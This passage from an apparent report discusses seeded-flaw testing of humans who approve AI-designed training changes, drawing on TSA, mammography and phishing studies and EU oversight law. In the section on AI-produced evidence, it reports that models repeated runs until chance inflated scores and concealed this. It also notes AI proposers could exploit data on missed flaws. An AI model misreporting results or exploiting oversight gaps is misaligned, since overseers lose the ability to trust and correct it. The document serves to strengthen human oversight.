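With approvers, two people independently review the same real proposals. If the first finds 12 natural flaws, the second finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists, then the second reviewer found half of the flaws that the first one found. Assuming the second reviewer found half of all the flaws, there are 20:

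natural flaws = found by first × found by second / found by both

Together the two reviewers found 16 different flaws, so the estimate is that both missed 4.

This formula also assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. Both reviewers tend to miss the hard ones, so their lists overlap heavily and the formula underestimates the total. Suppose there are 40 natural flaws, and each reviewer has a 55% chance of catching each of the 20 easy ones and a 5% chance of catching each of the 20 hard ones. On average, each reviewer finds 12 flaws, and about 6 of these are on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 24, which implies that the pair missed about 6 flaws when they actually missed about 22.

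Software studies have found errors in the same direction. Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the formula on documents with 15 to 29 known defects each. Six to eight professionals from a NASA centre had reviewed each document, and the researchers formed smaller teams from every possible combination of these reviewers. The estimates tended to be too low and were rather inaccurate with fewer than four reviewers. The researchers recommend a version called the jackknife, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults because software reviews don't fully meet its assumptions.

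Few companies will have four people independently review every training change. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, are more optimistic about pairs because they judged estimates by whether they led to the right decision rather than by their accuracy. In one example, two reviewers find 20 of 30 defects, and the company wants another review if they have found less than 57%. An estimate of 24 defects in total is 20% too low, so the reviewers appear to have found 83% of the defects instead of 67%. Both figures are above 57%, so the company is still right not to order another review.

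They then simulated 1,000 reviews in each of 48 situations, varying the difficulty of the defects and the skill of the reviewers. Chapman's version of the formula, which adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result, performed best. In the example with 12, 10 and 6, it gives 13 × 11 / 7 − 1, or about 19 flaws. Using it led to better decisions than the usual practice of never reviewing anything a second time. However, the simulation included only the kinds of difficulty they had built into it.

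It's safer for approvers of training changes to treat an estimate from two reviewers as a minimum. A high estimate is a good reason to look for more flaws, but a low one is weak evidence that few remain.

### Comparing years and combining companies

A small organisation can get a larger sample by combining several years of results, provided the tests stay comparable. The mix of easy and hard flaws is the most likely thing to change. The approver from earlier, who catches 95% of easy flaws and 20% of hard ones, could score 80% one year and 35% the next only because the mix changed.

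Testers can prevent this false decline by calculating the catch rate at each difficulty level and combining the rates with the same weights every year. With equal weights, the combined rate is 57.5% in both years. Testers need to plant enough flaws at each level, because catching 4 out of 7 gives a 95% confidence interval of 25% to 84%.

Scores on the TSA's projected threat images may not be comparable from one year to the next, because the images can change. According to GAO (2016), the agency may replace images that screeners usually identify with harder ones, and may adjust images that screeners often miss if they seem unrealistically difficult. These changes keep the test useful for training.

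Changing scorers can have the same effect. Screeners' pass rates on their annual proficiency tests dipped in 2010, after TSA staff took over the scoring from an outside contractor. Officials told GAO that the new scorers were less flexible. A company that changes its scorers should first have the new ones score some old decisions, to see whether they reach the same results.

Even with consistent scoring, a six-year average includes results from approvers, AI systems and training methods that the company may have since replaced. The company should publish the latest year's result next to the combined one, even though the one-year interval will be much wider.

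Several companies could instead combine their results from a single year. If six companies each planted 10 flaws, they would have 60 in total. But approvers at the same company share training, tools and deadlines, so their results would be correlated. If ρ were again 0.2, the 60 flaws would provide about as much information as 21 independent ones.

The companies would also need to plant similar flaws. About 80 local teams built the TSA's test bags, partly from items they bought themselves, and officials told GAO that differences between bags could make a threat easier or harder to detect. Companies could share flaw templates and scoring rules, and agree on how often to plant flaws. They would also have to separate routine approvals from those that received extra scrutiny. The TSA excludes tests with enhanced screening from its comparisons because closer inspection finds more.

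Each company's result should appear next to the combined figure. If three companies catch 9 out of 10 flaws and three catch 3 out of 10, the combined rate is 60%, which is far from any single company's rate.

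## What to do with the results

After scoring a round, the company has to decide whether to tell the approver, whom else to tell, and whether to retrain anyone, change the review process or reopen past approvals. Before the test, it should write down which results would lead to which actions, because people who dislike a score can find something wrong with the test afterwards.

### Telling the approver

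At the meeting after each round, approvers should be told how they did on both the controls and the seeded flaws, because their ordinary work gives them little reliable feedback.

The timing of feedback matters. Caruso and colleagues found that searchers needed more evidence to report a target when targets were rare. This effect was 0.97 standard deviations larger (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 1.86) in studies that told people after every answer whether they were right than in studies without feedback. When targets are rare, nearly all such feedback confirms that there was nothing to find.

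Feedback can have the opposite effect if people receive it while targets are common. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including working in pairs and slowing down. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback between longer stretches of rare targets without feedback. People apparently kept expecting targets after the burst ended. They also raised more false alarms, so the bursts may have made them more willing to report a target without making them better at telling targets from harmless items.

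A company could try something similar by following each live round with 20 practice proposals, half of them flawed, and giving the answer after each one. The searches in Wolfe's experiments took seconds, so the effect may not last for weeks in people who read documents. The testers shouldn't exaggerate an approver's misses. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram experiment in which exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report cancer.

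### Retraining

Everyone who reads mammograms for Britain's breast screening programme must take part in a testing scheme called PERFORMS. Twice a year, readers receive 60 difficult cases, about a third of them with cancer, and see the correct answers at the end. Among 452 readers in England, those with unusually poor test results found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in real screening, compared with 7.9 for the others. But the correlation between test and real detection rates was only 0.18, so a company shouldn't judge an individual approver by practice scores alone.

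In October 2021, PERFORMS added an optional set of cases meant to reduce false alarms. Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*, compared 317 readers' results on the regular tests before and after they took the optional set. The share of cases they recalled for further examination fell from 37.1% to 34.5%, and the share they correctly cleared rose from 83.3% to 88.0%. The summary doesn't mention a comparison group or give the share of cancers found, so the readers may have improved or just become more willing to clear people.

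Training people on cancers they missed can make them wrongly flag more healthy cases. In *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, Trieu, Lewis and colleagues (2021) gave 25 radiologists in Vietnam a practice set full of a type of tumour they often missed, showed them their errors, and then gave them a second, harder set. The share of cancers they caught rose by 11.4% in relative terms, but the share of healthy cases they cleared fell by 18.5%. They got better at marking the exact location of a tumour and slightly worse at telling cancer cases from healthy ones. The study had no control group, so we can't tell how much of this came from the training.

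Many employers run a version of these exercises in which they send staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks the link. The evidence on this version is much stronger. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-month trial that randomly assigned more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, to one of four kinds of training or to none. On average, the trained groups clicked only 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group (odds ratio 0.905, 95% confidence interval 0.863 to 0.950). How recently someone had taken the annual security course made no significant difference.

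One reason is that people barely looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Employees who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who received one but never finished it, though those who finished may have been more careful to begin with.

The training also reached only people who clicked on a fake email. About 10% of people did in a typical exercise, but 56% clicked at least once during the eight months, and hundreds who had avoided seven fake emails fell for the eighth. Similarly, an approver who catches one planted flaw may miss the next, so the testers should explain every flaw to all the approvers in the round, including those who caught it.

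An hour with a colleague would probably hold approvers' attention better than a web page held that of hospital staff, so 1.7 points may be too pessimistic an estimate. But training has a second risk. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a study of phishing training at another company, found that the training could leave employees overconfident. A company should retest approvers after training, with new flaws and new controls, before it relies on any improvement.

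### Changing the process

If several approvers miss the same flaw, the company should look for a way to catch it without relying on them. For the outdated list of test problems in the worked example, a short program could compare the dates of the list and the benchmark and refuse to start the run if they didn't match. Flaws that need judgement are harder to catch this way, but the company could add a specific question to the approver's instructions, require a decision before the approver sees the AI reviewer's report, or add a second approver. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting extra targets did not improve detection over having two people screen the images, so a company that plants flaws mainly to keep approvers alert might do as well with a second approver.

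The TSA has had trouble fixing the weaknesses its covert tests find. In 2015 it set up a process to fix weaknesses that affect the whole agency, and its inspection office submitted nine found through covert tests. GAO reported in 2019 that the process had not fixed any of them by September 2018. The TSA had closed one after two years because the office concerned changed its policy. The other eight had been open for four months to two and a half years, and three of them had waited four, five and seven months for an office to take charge.

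Some of these repairs were difficult, and only three of the nine weaknesses directly concerned passenger and bag screening. Still, GAO found that the process had no timetable and no set way to escalate stalled cases. Changes in leadership and staff had delayed two repairs by more than two years.

Another part of the TSA did use test results to fix a problem. In early 2016, it analysed covert tests and found that X-ray operators had trouble judging certain kinds of object. It tried new rules at several airports, such as making passengers take electronics larger than a phone out of their bags. Detection improved, and the TSA introduced the rules nationwide. The analysis identified the task that operators were failing at, which an overall detection rate couldn't have done.

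Sometimes the test itself needs fixing. According to GAO's later update, the TSA concluded after the audit that its test results were too unreliable for national analysis and developed a new programme, Index Testing.

A company can avoid the worst of these delays by giving each type of flaw that was missed an owner, a deadline and a retest, and by escalating overdue repairs to a senior executive. It should mark a weakness as fixed only after approvers or software have stopped a new flaw of the same type. It should also report the number of unfixed weaknesses next to the catch rate, because it could truthfully say that it tests its approvers even if the catch rate had stayed at 40% for three years.

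### Reopening past approvals

A low catch rate suggests that flawed changes have already been approved, but rereading every approved change takes a lot of work. Suppose 5% of proposals are flawed, and an approver stops 60% of the flawed ones and 10% of the sound ones. Among 200 approved changes, about 5 would be flawed. If the approver stopped only 30% of flawed proposals, about 8 would be flawed. In both cases, someone would have to reread at least 24 sound changes for every flawed one, and would still miss some of the flaws.

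It's usually better to search for the type of flaw the approver missed. Software could take just minutes to check every past settings file for an outdated list. For flaws that software can't find, a different person should reread the most important changes still in use. That person should know what to look for, since a specific request greatly improved detection in the 2022 code-review experiment.

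If the company finds a flaw in a change that has already shaped a finished model, it can no longer withdraw the change. It may have to discard some of the model's test scores, retrain the model or warn people who relied on the scores.

### Whom to inform

The person in charge of the approval process needs the full results, including which flaws got through. Senior executives need the catch rate with its interval, the false rejection rate and the list of overdue repairs. If the company reopens a team's past changes, it should tell the team why. Managers should see individual approvers' results only if the company disclosed this in its notice to approvers.

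The AI systems that design training changes shouldn't have access to the detailed results, because they could use a list of the flaws people missed to get bad changes approved. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, that attackers may exploit oversight arrangements.

### How a pass mark distorts behaviour

UC San Diego Health promised employees that their phishing test results would not affect their employment. A company that sets a pass mark for its approvers and attaches consequences to it gives them and their managers a reason to raise scores without improving the reviews.

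| What people may do | Countermeasure | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Approvers reject more of everything | Set a maximum false rejection rate as well as a minimum catch rate | About as many controls as flaws, and time to review them |
| Approvers learn the look of planted proposals | Retire flaws after use and change the writers | Constant writing and checking |
| Someone warns the approvers | Have outsiders run some tests unannounced and compare the results | Outsiders' time, and their access to confidential work |
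| Managers choose easy flaws | Fix the mix of difficulty, and let an outsider draw the flaws at random | A graded pool several times larger than the test |

Approver A from the first section could reach a pass mark of 80% by being stricter, without getting better at spotting flaws, but would then reject 24% of sound proposals instead of 10%. A maximum false rejection rate of 15% would rule this out, though the company would need enough controls to measure that rate.

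The choice of flaws can matter even more. About 31% of the hospital employees who received a fake email about vacation policy clicked on it, but fewer than 2% clicked on one about a login problem. A manager who sent the vacation email one year and the login email the next would appear to have reduced failures by 29 percentage points, about 17 times the effect of the training.

Starting in fiscal year 2018, the TSA evaluated airport managers partly on whether their local test results were close to those of headquarters testers. This gives managers less reason to make local tests easy, because inflated scores widen the gap. In the first half of that year, the gap for checkpoint tests had generally narrowed but was still larger than the TSA allowed.

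A small test also makes a pass mark unfair. If the mark is 8 out of 10, an approver who catches 80% of flaws in the long run will fail about a third of the time. It makes more sense to treat a low score as a reason to look into workload, tools and instructions, and to add a second approver in the meantime. Dismissing someone or cutting their pay would need much stronger evidence.

### What European law requires

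Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act deals with human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The maker has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to this task must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
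- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

For some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

As adopted in 2024, the Act was to apply Article 14 to most high-risk uses from August 2026, and to AI in products that other safety laws already cover from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Companies should check which dates are in force before planning around them.

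Article 14 probably doesn't cover most approvals of training changes, because it concerns high-risk systems in use, not an AI company's internal research. It's still relevant, because the regulators who enforce it need a way to tell whether human oversight works.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to test whether human oversight meets regulatory requirements. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that overseers have been told about automation bias, have had training and have a stop button. This takes few resources, but all three can be true of a person who approves everything. In an empirical test, such as a seeded-flaw test, overseers would work with the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they noticed its errors and overrode them.

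Empirical tests need specialists and often several studies, their results may not carry over to another workplace, and it's unclear how often to repeat them after the system or the staff change. For these reasons, Langer and colleagues suggest combining methods, for example starting with a checklist and adding an empirical test if the answers aren't clear enough. They also warn that, without concrete standards, a company could present almost any arrangement as compliant. For approvers of training changes, a checklist could establish that a release key exists and that approvers have the authority to refuse, but only their decisions on flawed proposals can show whether they would use that authority well.

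### How an inspector could run the test

No international agreement provides for seeded-flaw tests of approvers. The nearest model is the inspector general's covert testing of the TSA, which takes place within a single government. The proposal below describes how an inspector could test a company's approvers without carrying away the company's secrets.

1. Company specialists write a pool of 60 flawed proposals and 60 controls on a computer that stays on the premises. Outsiders would rarely know the company's systems well enough to write all of them.
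2. The inspector and a few outside experts, all bound to confidentiality, read the pool there. They remove unrealistic proposals, grade the rest for difficulty and add several flaws of their own.
3. The company calculates a cryptographic hash of each proposal and its answer key. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, but doesn't reveal what the file contains. The inspector takes away the hashes.
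4. The inspector draws 20 flawed proposals and 20 controls at random and decides when each enters the queue. Apart from the inspector, only the employees who submit them and the person who controls the release of approved changes know which proposals are planted.
5. The review software copies each decision to the inspector's computer on the premises as soon as the approver makes it, so that nobody can change it later.
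6. At the end, the inspector checks the proposals and answer keys against the hashes and scores the decisions.

The inspector would hold the key to the test, but most of the information would stay inside the company:

| Stays on the premises | Goes to the inspectorate | Becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals, code, data, answer keys and approvers' names | Hashes, results by difficulty and broad type of flaw, how densely the inspector planted flaws, and overdue repairs | Overall catch rate and false rejection rate with their intervals, and the number of overdue repairs |

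The company could still cheat, because its writers know most of the flaws in the pool and could coach the approvers on them. The flaws that the outside experts added provide a check, because coached approvers would do much better on the company's flaws than on equally difficult ones from outside. Each round includes only a few outside flaws, so the inspector would need several rounds to notice anything but a large difference.

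A company could also bypass the approver for its riskiest changes. To detect this, the inspector would need to compare the jobs that ran on the training computers with the approvals on record. That requires access to the computers' logs, which companies may resist more strongly than the test itself, because the inspector could see from the logs how much computing each project uses.

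## What a catch rate would show about AI-designed training changes

### How many approved changes are flawed

A company tests its approvers mainly to learn how many flawed changes they let through, and the catch rate is only one part of that calculation. In the letters of the first section, *p* is the share of proposals that are flawed, *C* is the catch rate and *F* is the false rejection rate. Then

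share of approved changes that are flawed = *p*(1 − *C*) / [*p*(1 − *C*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*)]

The share of approved changes that are flawed is the number of flawed proposals approved divided by the number of all proposals approved. Suppose 2% of proposals are flawed and approvers reject 5% of the sound ones. Of 10,000 proposals, 200 are flawed and 9,800 are sound, and the approvers pass 9,310 of the sound ones. If they catch 60% of the flawed ones, they pass the other 80, so about 0.9% of approved changes are flawed. If they catch only 13.6%, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, they pass about 173, and the share is about 1.8%, compared with 2% if there were no approver.

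Nobody knows *p*, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Share of proposals that are flawed | Flawed after approval, catch rate 60% | Flawed after approval, catch rate 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 9.2% |
| 30% | 15% | 28% |

A test still shows how much approval helps, because *p* drops out if the company works with odds, the ratio of flawed proposals to sound ones:

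odds after approval = odds before approval × (1 − *C*) / (1 − *F*)

With a false rejection rate of 5%, approval multiplies the odds of a flaw by 0.42 (a 58% reduction) if the catch rate is 60%, and by 0.91 (a 9% reduction) if it is 13.6%. These reductions are the same whatever the odds were before review.

Both formulas require the catch rate for natural flaws, which may differ from the rate measured with seeded flaws. In the 2% example, if reviewers caught 30% of natural flaws instead of 60%, about 1.5% of approved changes would be flawed, not 0.9%.

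### Why a low catch rate proves more than a high one

Testers can plant only flaws that people understand. Some natural flaws are also of this kind, and a careful person could find them in the proposal and its files. Others may be hidden, meaning that nobody could find them before training. The catch rate for all natural flaws is the average of the rates for visible and hidden flaws, weighted by how common each kind is.

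Suppose approvers catch 5% of hidden flaws by luck or intuition, and that they catch visible natural flaws as often as planted ones:

| Share of natural flaws that are visible | All natural flaws caught, if the test result is 14% | All natural flaws caught, if the test result is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14% | 90% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 48% |
| 20% | 7% | 22% |

If reviewers catch 14% of the seeded flaws, approval is weak in every row. If they catch 90%, approval might stop nearly all flaws or only about a fifth of them. A low catch rate on flaws that people can see is therefore strong evidence that approval is weak, but a high one is only weak evidence that approval would stop the flaws people can't see.

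Approvers may sometimes miss planted flaws for good reasons. The flaws may be harder to find than natural ones, or an approver may know that a program checks the dates of the test-problem lists and so spend the time on the reward instead. These possibilities are reasons to run the trial with independent readers before the test and to record where in the whole process each flaw is stopped. If most of those readers found the flaw in the same files and no later step would have stopped it, neither reason excuses the miss.

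The other half of the argument is more open to dispute. Catching planted flaws takes habits that also help with flaws nobody planted. An approver who always compares the number of training runs the AI started with the number it reported will notice missing runs, whatever the reason they are missing. A high catch rate is therefore evidence of good habits as well as knowledge of particular flaws.

How far such habits carry over is uncertain. In the studies described earlier, students who got better at finding one letter got no better at finding another, and British mammogram readers' test results correlated only weakly with their detection of real cancers. A company can measure some of this by keeping a few types of flaw out of every test, training session and notice, then planting them once. If approvers catch 85% of the unfamiliar flaws and 90% of the familiar ones, their skill is fairly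 general. If they catch 30% and 90%, they have mainly learned to spot the types of flaw used in the tests. A person would still have thought of the unfamiliar types, so this method reduces the asymmetry but doesn't remove it.

The share of natural flaws that are hidden matters, and several features of training changes suggest that it is larger than in baggage screening or code review.

### Effects that appear only after training

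A programmer can test a website repair by running it, but the effect of new training data on a model is much harder to predict from reading the data. MINT Research's *Frontier Model Risks and Assurance* (2026) cites work by Seoirse Murray and colleagues on post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a finished model behaves. They found that incidental features of the data can trigger a behaviour in contexts where nobody intended it. For example, if all the short answers in a data set followed politely worded questions, a model might learn to be brief with polite people. An approver who read a hundred of those answers might see nothing wrong, because each one could be correct.

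A related effect is emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow set of harmful or risky answers makes a model misbehave much more broadly. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, mention an AI agent's finding that training on only the style of such answers didn't have this broad effect. The finding comes from a paper that experts rejected, so it may not hold up. If it does, an approver would have to know which of two odd-looking data sets is dangerous, which the agent learned only by training models on them.

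Testers can include flaws of this kind by replaying a past change whose bad effect nobody foresaw. They shouldn't count a miss against the approver, since the files may contain no clue. But if no approver stops the change and no trial reader sees anything wrong with it, the company learns that reading proposals won't catch this kind of flaw, so it needs to check the trained model.

### Changes that are sound alone and harmful together

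In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT and soon withdrew the update because the model had become sycophantic, or too ready to flatter and agree with users. The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI initially judged that each change had "looked beneficial individually" but that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy.

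One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Someone who reviewed only the new reward could reasonably have approved it, since a thumbs-down often means something went wrong.

A catch rate for single proposals doesn't measure how well an approver spots changes that are sound alone but clash when combined. Twenty approved changes make 190 pairs, and an approver who sees one proposal at a time reviews none of them. If a company has someone approve the full list of changes before a large training run, testers could test that person separately by planting two such changes. For instance, one might add a reward for user ratings while the other reduces the weight of the reward for accuracy.

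### Evidence that the AI produced

The person approving an AI-designed change usually judges it by a trial that the same AI ran and described. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment at the research group Epoch AI in which this evidence was misleading. Two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better post-training method. The researchers compared the results with a recent human-designed method that the models had never seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real gain.

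Both models reported better results than that. They had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate the figures. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some measurements, and Sol did not mention them. Both also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or already existed. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all the AI's research carefully.

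Repeating a run and reporting only the best result can produce a convincing but false gain. If a score varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1 point, the best of 10 runs of a useless method will look about 1.5 points better than the method really is. Approvers couldn't detect this from a write-up that reported only one run, but they could from a log of every job on the training computers. They therefore need a log that the proposing AI can't edit or summarise for them.

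Other agents were more candid. Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The original papers' authors then reviewed the agent's two papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt by the agent to hide or misrepresent results. It had started with more marketable claims and dropped them when its experiments failed.

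GPT-5.6 Sol inflated its results for Epoch AI but openly reported a negative result when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with it. Epoch AI's task set a score to beat, which may explain the difference. Proposed training changes usually have one too, so approvers should probably expect inflated evidence more often than those two papers suggest. But both studies used only a handful of runs, and companies have released newer models since.

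The rejected papers had flaws that are hard to plant. The agent tested promising ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data, abandoned them too early, and drew conclusions that were too broad. AI reviewers raised many of the same faults, but they listed the fatal ones alongside minor complaints, and the agent treated them all as equally important. An approver who relies on such a review could read about a fatal flaw and overlook its importance.

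In fifteen rounds, the agent's own reviewer never recommended accepting a draft. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so nobody can tell whether the reviewer recognised poor work or would have rejected anything. A seeded-flaw test without control proposals would leave the same doubt about human approvers.

The people who run a seeded-flaw test should let the company's usual AI write up the flawed trial in its usual way, because a tester's plain description would remove the persuasive writing that approvers have to see through.

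### Approvers who know less than the proposer

Kirgis and colleagues doubted that a reviewer with a few hours could establish whether an AI's finding was correct, new and useful, so they asked the original authors, who had worked on the same questions for months, to grade the papers. Most approvers at a company would be more like that reviewer than like the authors.

The gap may grow. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses an assessment of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (range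 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own research probably caused most of the acceleration. But an AI can speed up research considerably through fast engineering and still show the poor judgement criticised in the two papers.

Approvers may also lose skills they no longer practise, the risk that Mitchell and colleagues described. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, concludes that oversight "becomes a signature" when overseers can no longer do the work unaided. Requiring approvers to be able to do the work themselves is too strict for some flaws. For example, an approver can search the training data for test problems without being able to invent a data filter. The requirement seems about right for others, such as flaws in a new reward, where judging the idea may take nearly as much understanding as having it.

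Testers also know less than the proposing AI, so they face the same limit. If its methods go beyond what anyone at the company understands, testers will keep planting mistakes they understand, and the catch rate could stay at 90% while a growing share of natural flaws becomes hidden. A company should therefore ask testers every year what share of real proposals they understood well enough to put a flaw into. If that share falls from 95% to 60%, an unchanged catch rate applies to a much smaller share of proposals.

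### Few decisions with large consequences

A catch rate is an average, so it suits many similar decisions better than major training changes, which are few and differ a lot in how much harm they could do. An approver who catches nine flaws in ten might still miss one in the main reward used to train the company's next model.

Small risks also add up when one model includes many changes. Suppose a model combines 50 approved changes and flaws occur independently. In the example with 2% flawed proposals, the chance that at least one approved change is flawed is about 35% if approvers catch 60% of flaws, and about 60% if they catch 13.6%. If the company can't easily correct the model after release, 35% may be a more useful figure to give executives than the 0.9% risk for a single approved change.

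The average could also understate how often people catch flaws in big decisions, because they presumably take more care over them and several people usually take part. Chan and colleagues suggest that the sign-off for decisions such as launching a training run include a short survey asking how AI was involved and what oversight people exercised. The answers would show whether important changes get more scrutiny, but not whether that scrutiny catches flaws.

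All of this concerns honest mistakes and careless overstatement. A good catch rate would be even weaker evidence if an AI deliberately tried to deceive its approvers.

### The objection that human approval gives false assurance

Some critics think requiring human approval can do harm even when the approvers are conscientious. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents on algorithms in areas such as policing, sentencing and child welfare. Nearly all the evidence suggested that people can't reliably do the oversight these policies ask of them. People follow wrong advice, and when they overrule an algorithm, they often make the decision worse.

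In Green's view, the requirement therefore makes the public and policymakers feel safe about algorithms that shouldn't be in use. It also shifts blame from the people who chose the algorithm to the people who work with it. After a faulty facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department's leaders and the vendors had chosen to use it.

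Much the same objection applies to training changes. A company that announces "a human approves every change" may reassure regulators and its own staff, and so make it easier to let an AI design more of the changes. If the approvers stop few flaws, everyone might have been more careful without human approval.

A seeded-flaw test answers part of this well, because a company that has measured a catch rate of 14% can no longer honestly present approval as protection. Green similarly proposes that an organisation that wants to rely on human oversight should first produce evidence that it works, in experiments with ordinary people and then with practitioners, and should keep monitoring it afterwards.

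But a measurement removes false assurance only for the people who see it, so if the company keeps a failing result to itself, outsiders remain as reassured as before. A good result can even add to false assurance, because "our approvers catch 90% of flaws" leaves out that testers chose the flaws. Green also argues that effective oversight would still lend legitimacy to a system that shouldn't exist. A high catch rate gives someone who thinks no AI should redesign its successor no reason to change their mind.

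Green advises that people who don't trust an algorithm without frequent corrections should improve it or stop using it. Likewise, a company whose approvers miss most visible flaws could reduce *p* by having the AI work on simpler changes or by automatically discarding weak proposals. It could also stop using the AI for some kinds of change. Telling the approvers to try harder is the easiest response, but the experiments on training and warnings suggest it is among the least likely to be enough.

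### How other measures of approval compare

A report from a research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, proposes judging oversight by several measures together, including whether people detect wrong outputs, how quickly they act and what happens in the long run. For approvers of training changes, the main candidates detect different things:

| Measure | What it detects that the others miss | What it can't detect |
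|---|---|---|
| Seeded-flaw test | The share of known flaws that approvers stop | Kinds of flaw that nobody thought to plant |
| Review time | A rushed decision on a particular real proposal, on the same day | Whether a slow reader understood the proposal |
| Rejection rate | A change in strictness across the whole real queue, week by week | Whether approvers rejected the right proposals |
| Later re-review | Natural flaws that a fresh reader can see, and sound proposals that approvers rejected | Flaws that both readers miss |
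| Trial run of an approved change | Effects that appear only after training | Effects that the trial doesn't measure, or that appear only at full scale |

Review time is easy to measure because the review software can record it for every proposal. If an approver passes a 40-page proposal in 90 seconds, something is clearly wrong, even without a planted flaw to test the review. Chan and colleagues, who suggest tracking how AI researchers divide their working time, warn that time isn't a reliable sign of quality and that software can't record how hard someone is thinking. The recorded time can also include periods when the file was open but the approver wasn't reading it.

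The rejection rate is overrated as a measure of oversight. Green describes European guidance under which a decision may count as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Regular disagreement then becomes a sign of meaningful oversight, but random rejections would meet that standard too. A sudden change in the rate is still worth investigating. If rejections fall by half in the month after a new AI system arrives, either the proposals have improved or the approvers have started to trust them too much, and a seeded-flaw test could help show which.

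Re-review is the only measure in the table in which a second person looks for natural flaws. Chan and colleagues describe a thorough version, in which a company takes random samples of AI-generated work and records what review each item had, which defects were found, when, and how serious they were. Like reopening past approvals, re-review requires a lot of reading. If 0.9% of approved changes are flawed and the second reader catches 60% of those, finding 10 flaws means rereading nearly 2,000 changes. The two readers may also simply disagree, as the NeurIPS committees did over many papers. The company should therefore count an approval as a mistake only if the second reader names a defect and someone else confirms it.

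Trial runs of approved changes come closest to finding hidden flaws, but OpenAI's sycophantic update had passed one. The company had given the new model to a small number of users, and the results looked good. Its experts had also used the model in what OpenAI informally called "vibe checks" (Willison, 2025), and some felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users' reactions were positive, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call", according to FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025). The experts had noticed something that the measurements had not shown, but only once they could use the trained model. So a company might get more from an approver's judgement by asking for a second approval after the trial run, when the approver can use the model.

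The company can learn from disagreement between the measures. If approvers catch 90% of planted flaws but a re-review keeps finding natural ones, the planted flaws are probably too easy or of the wrong kinds. If careful readers pass a change twice and the trial run then goes wrong, the flaw may have been hidden, and the company should look for similar flaws with more trial runs instead of more reading.

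None of these measures covers a change that never reaches an approver. For such changes, Chan and colleagues propose listing the actions that AI systems may take with each level of human approval, including no approval. Publishing this list next to the catch rate would show how much of the AI's work the catch rate applies to.

### Given, attentive and competent approval

"A human approved it" can mean that an authorised person consented to this version of the change before it ran, that the person read the proposal properly and made the checks it called for, or that the person knew enough to recognise a flaw if there was one. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

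These claims fit well with *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, in which Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that oversight reduces risk only if the overseer has the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions and the right intentions. Their example of poor self-control is a job so dull that a normal person's mind can't help wandering, and reviewing some approval queues is that dull.

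| Claim | What the approver needs | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Approval was given | Power to stop the change | Signed records, and a release key without which nothing runs |
| Approval was attentive | Self-control and the right intentions | Catch rate on easy flaws, false rejection rate and a log of the checks made |
| Approval was competent | Enough knowledge of the change | Catch rate on hard flaws of many types, and independent re-review |

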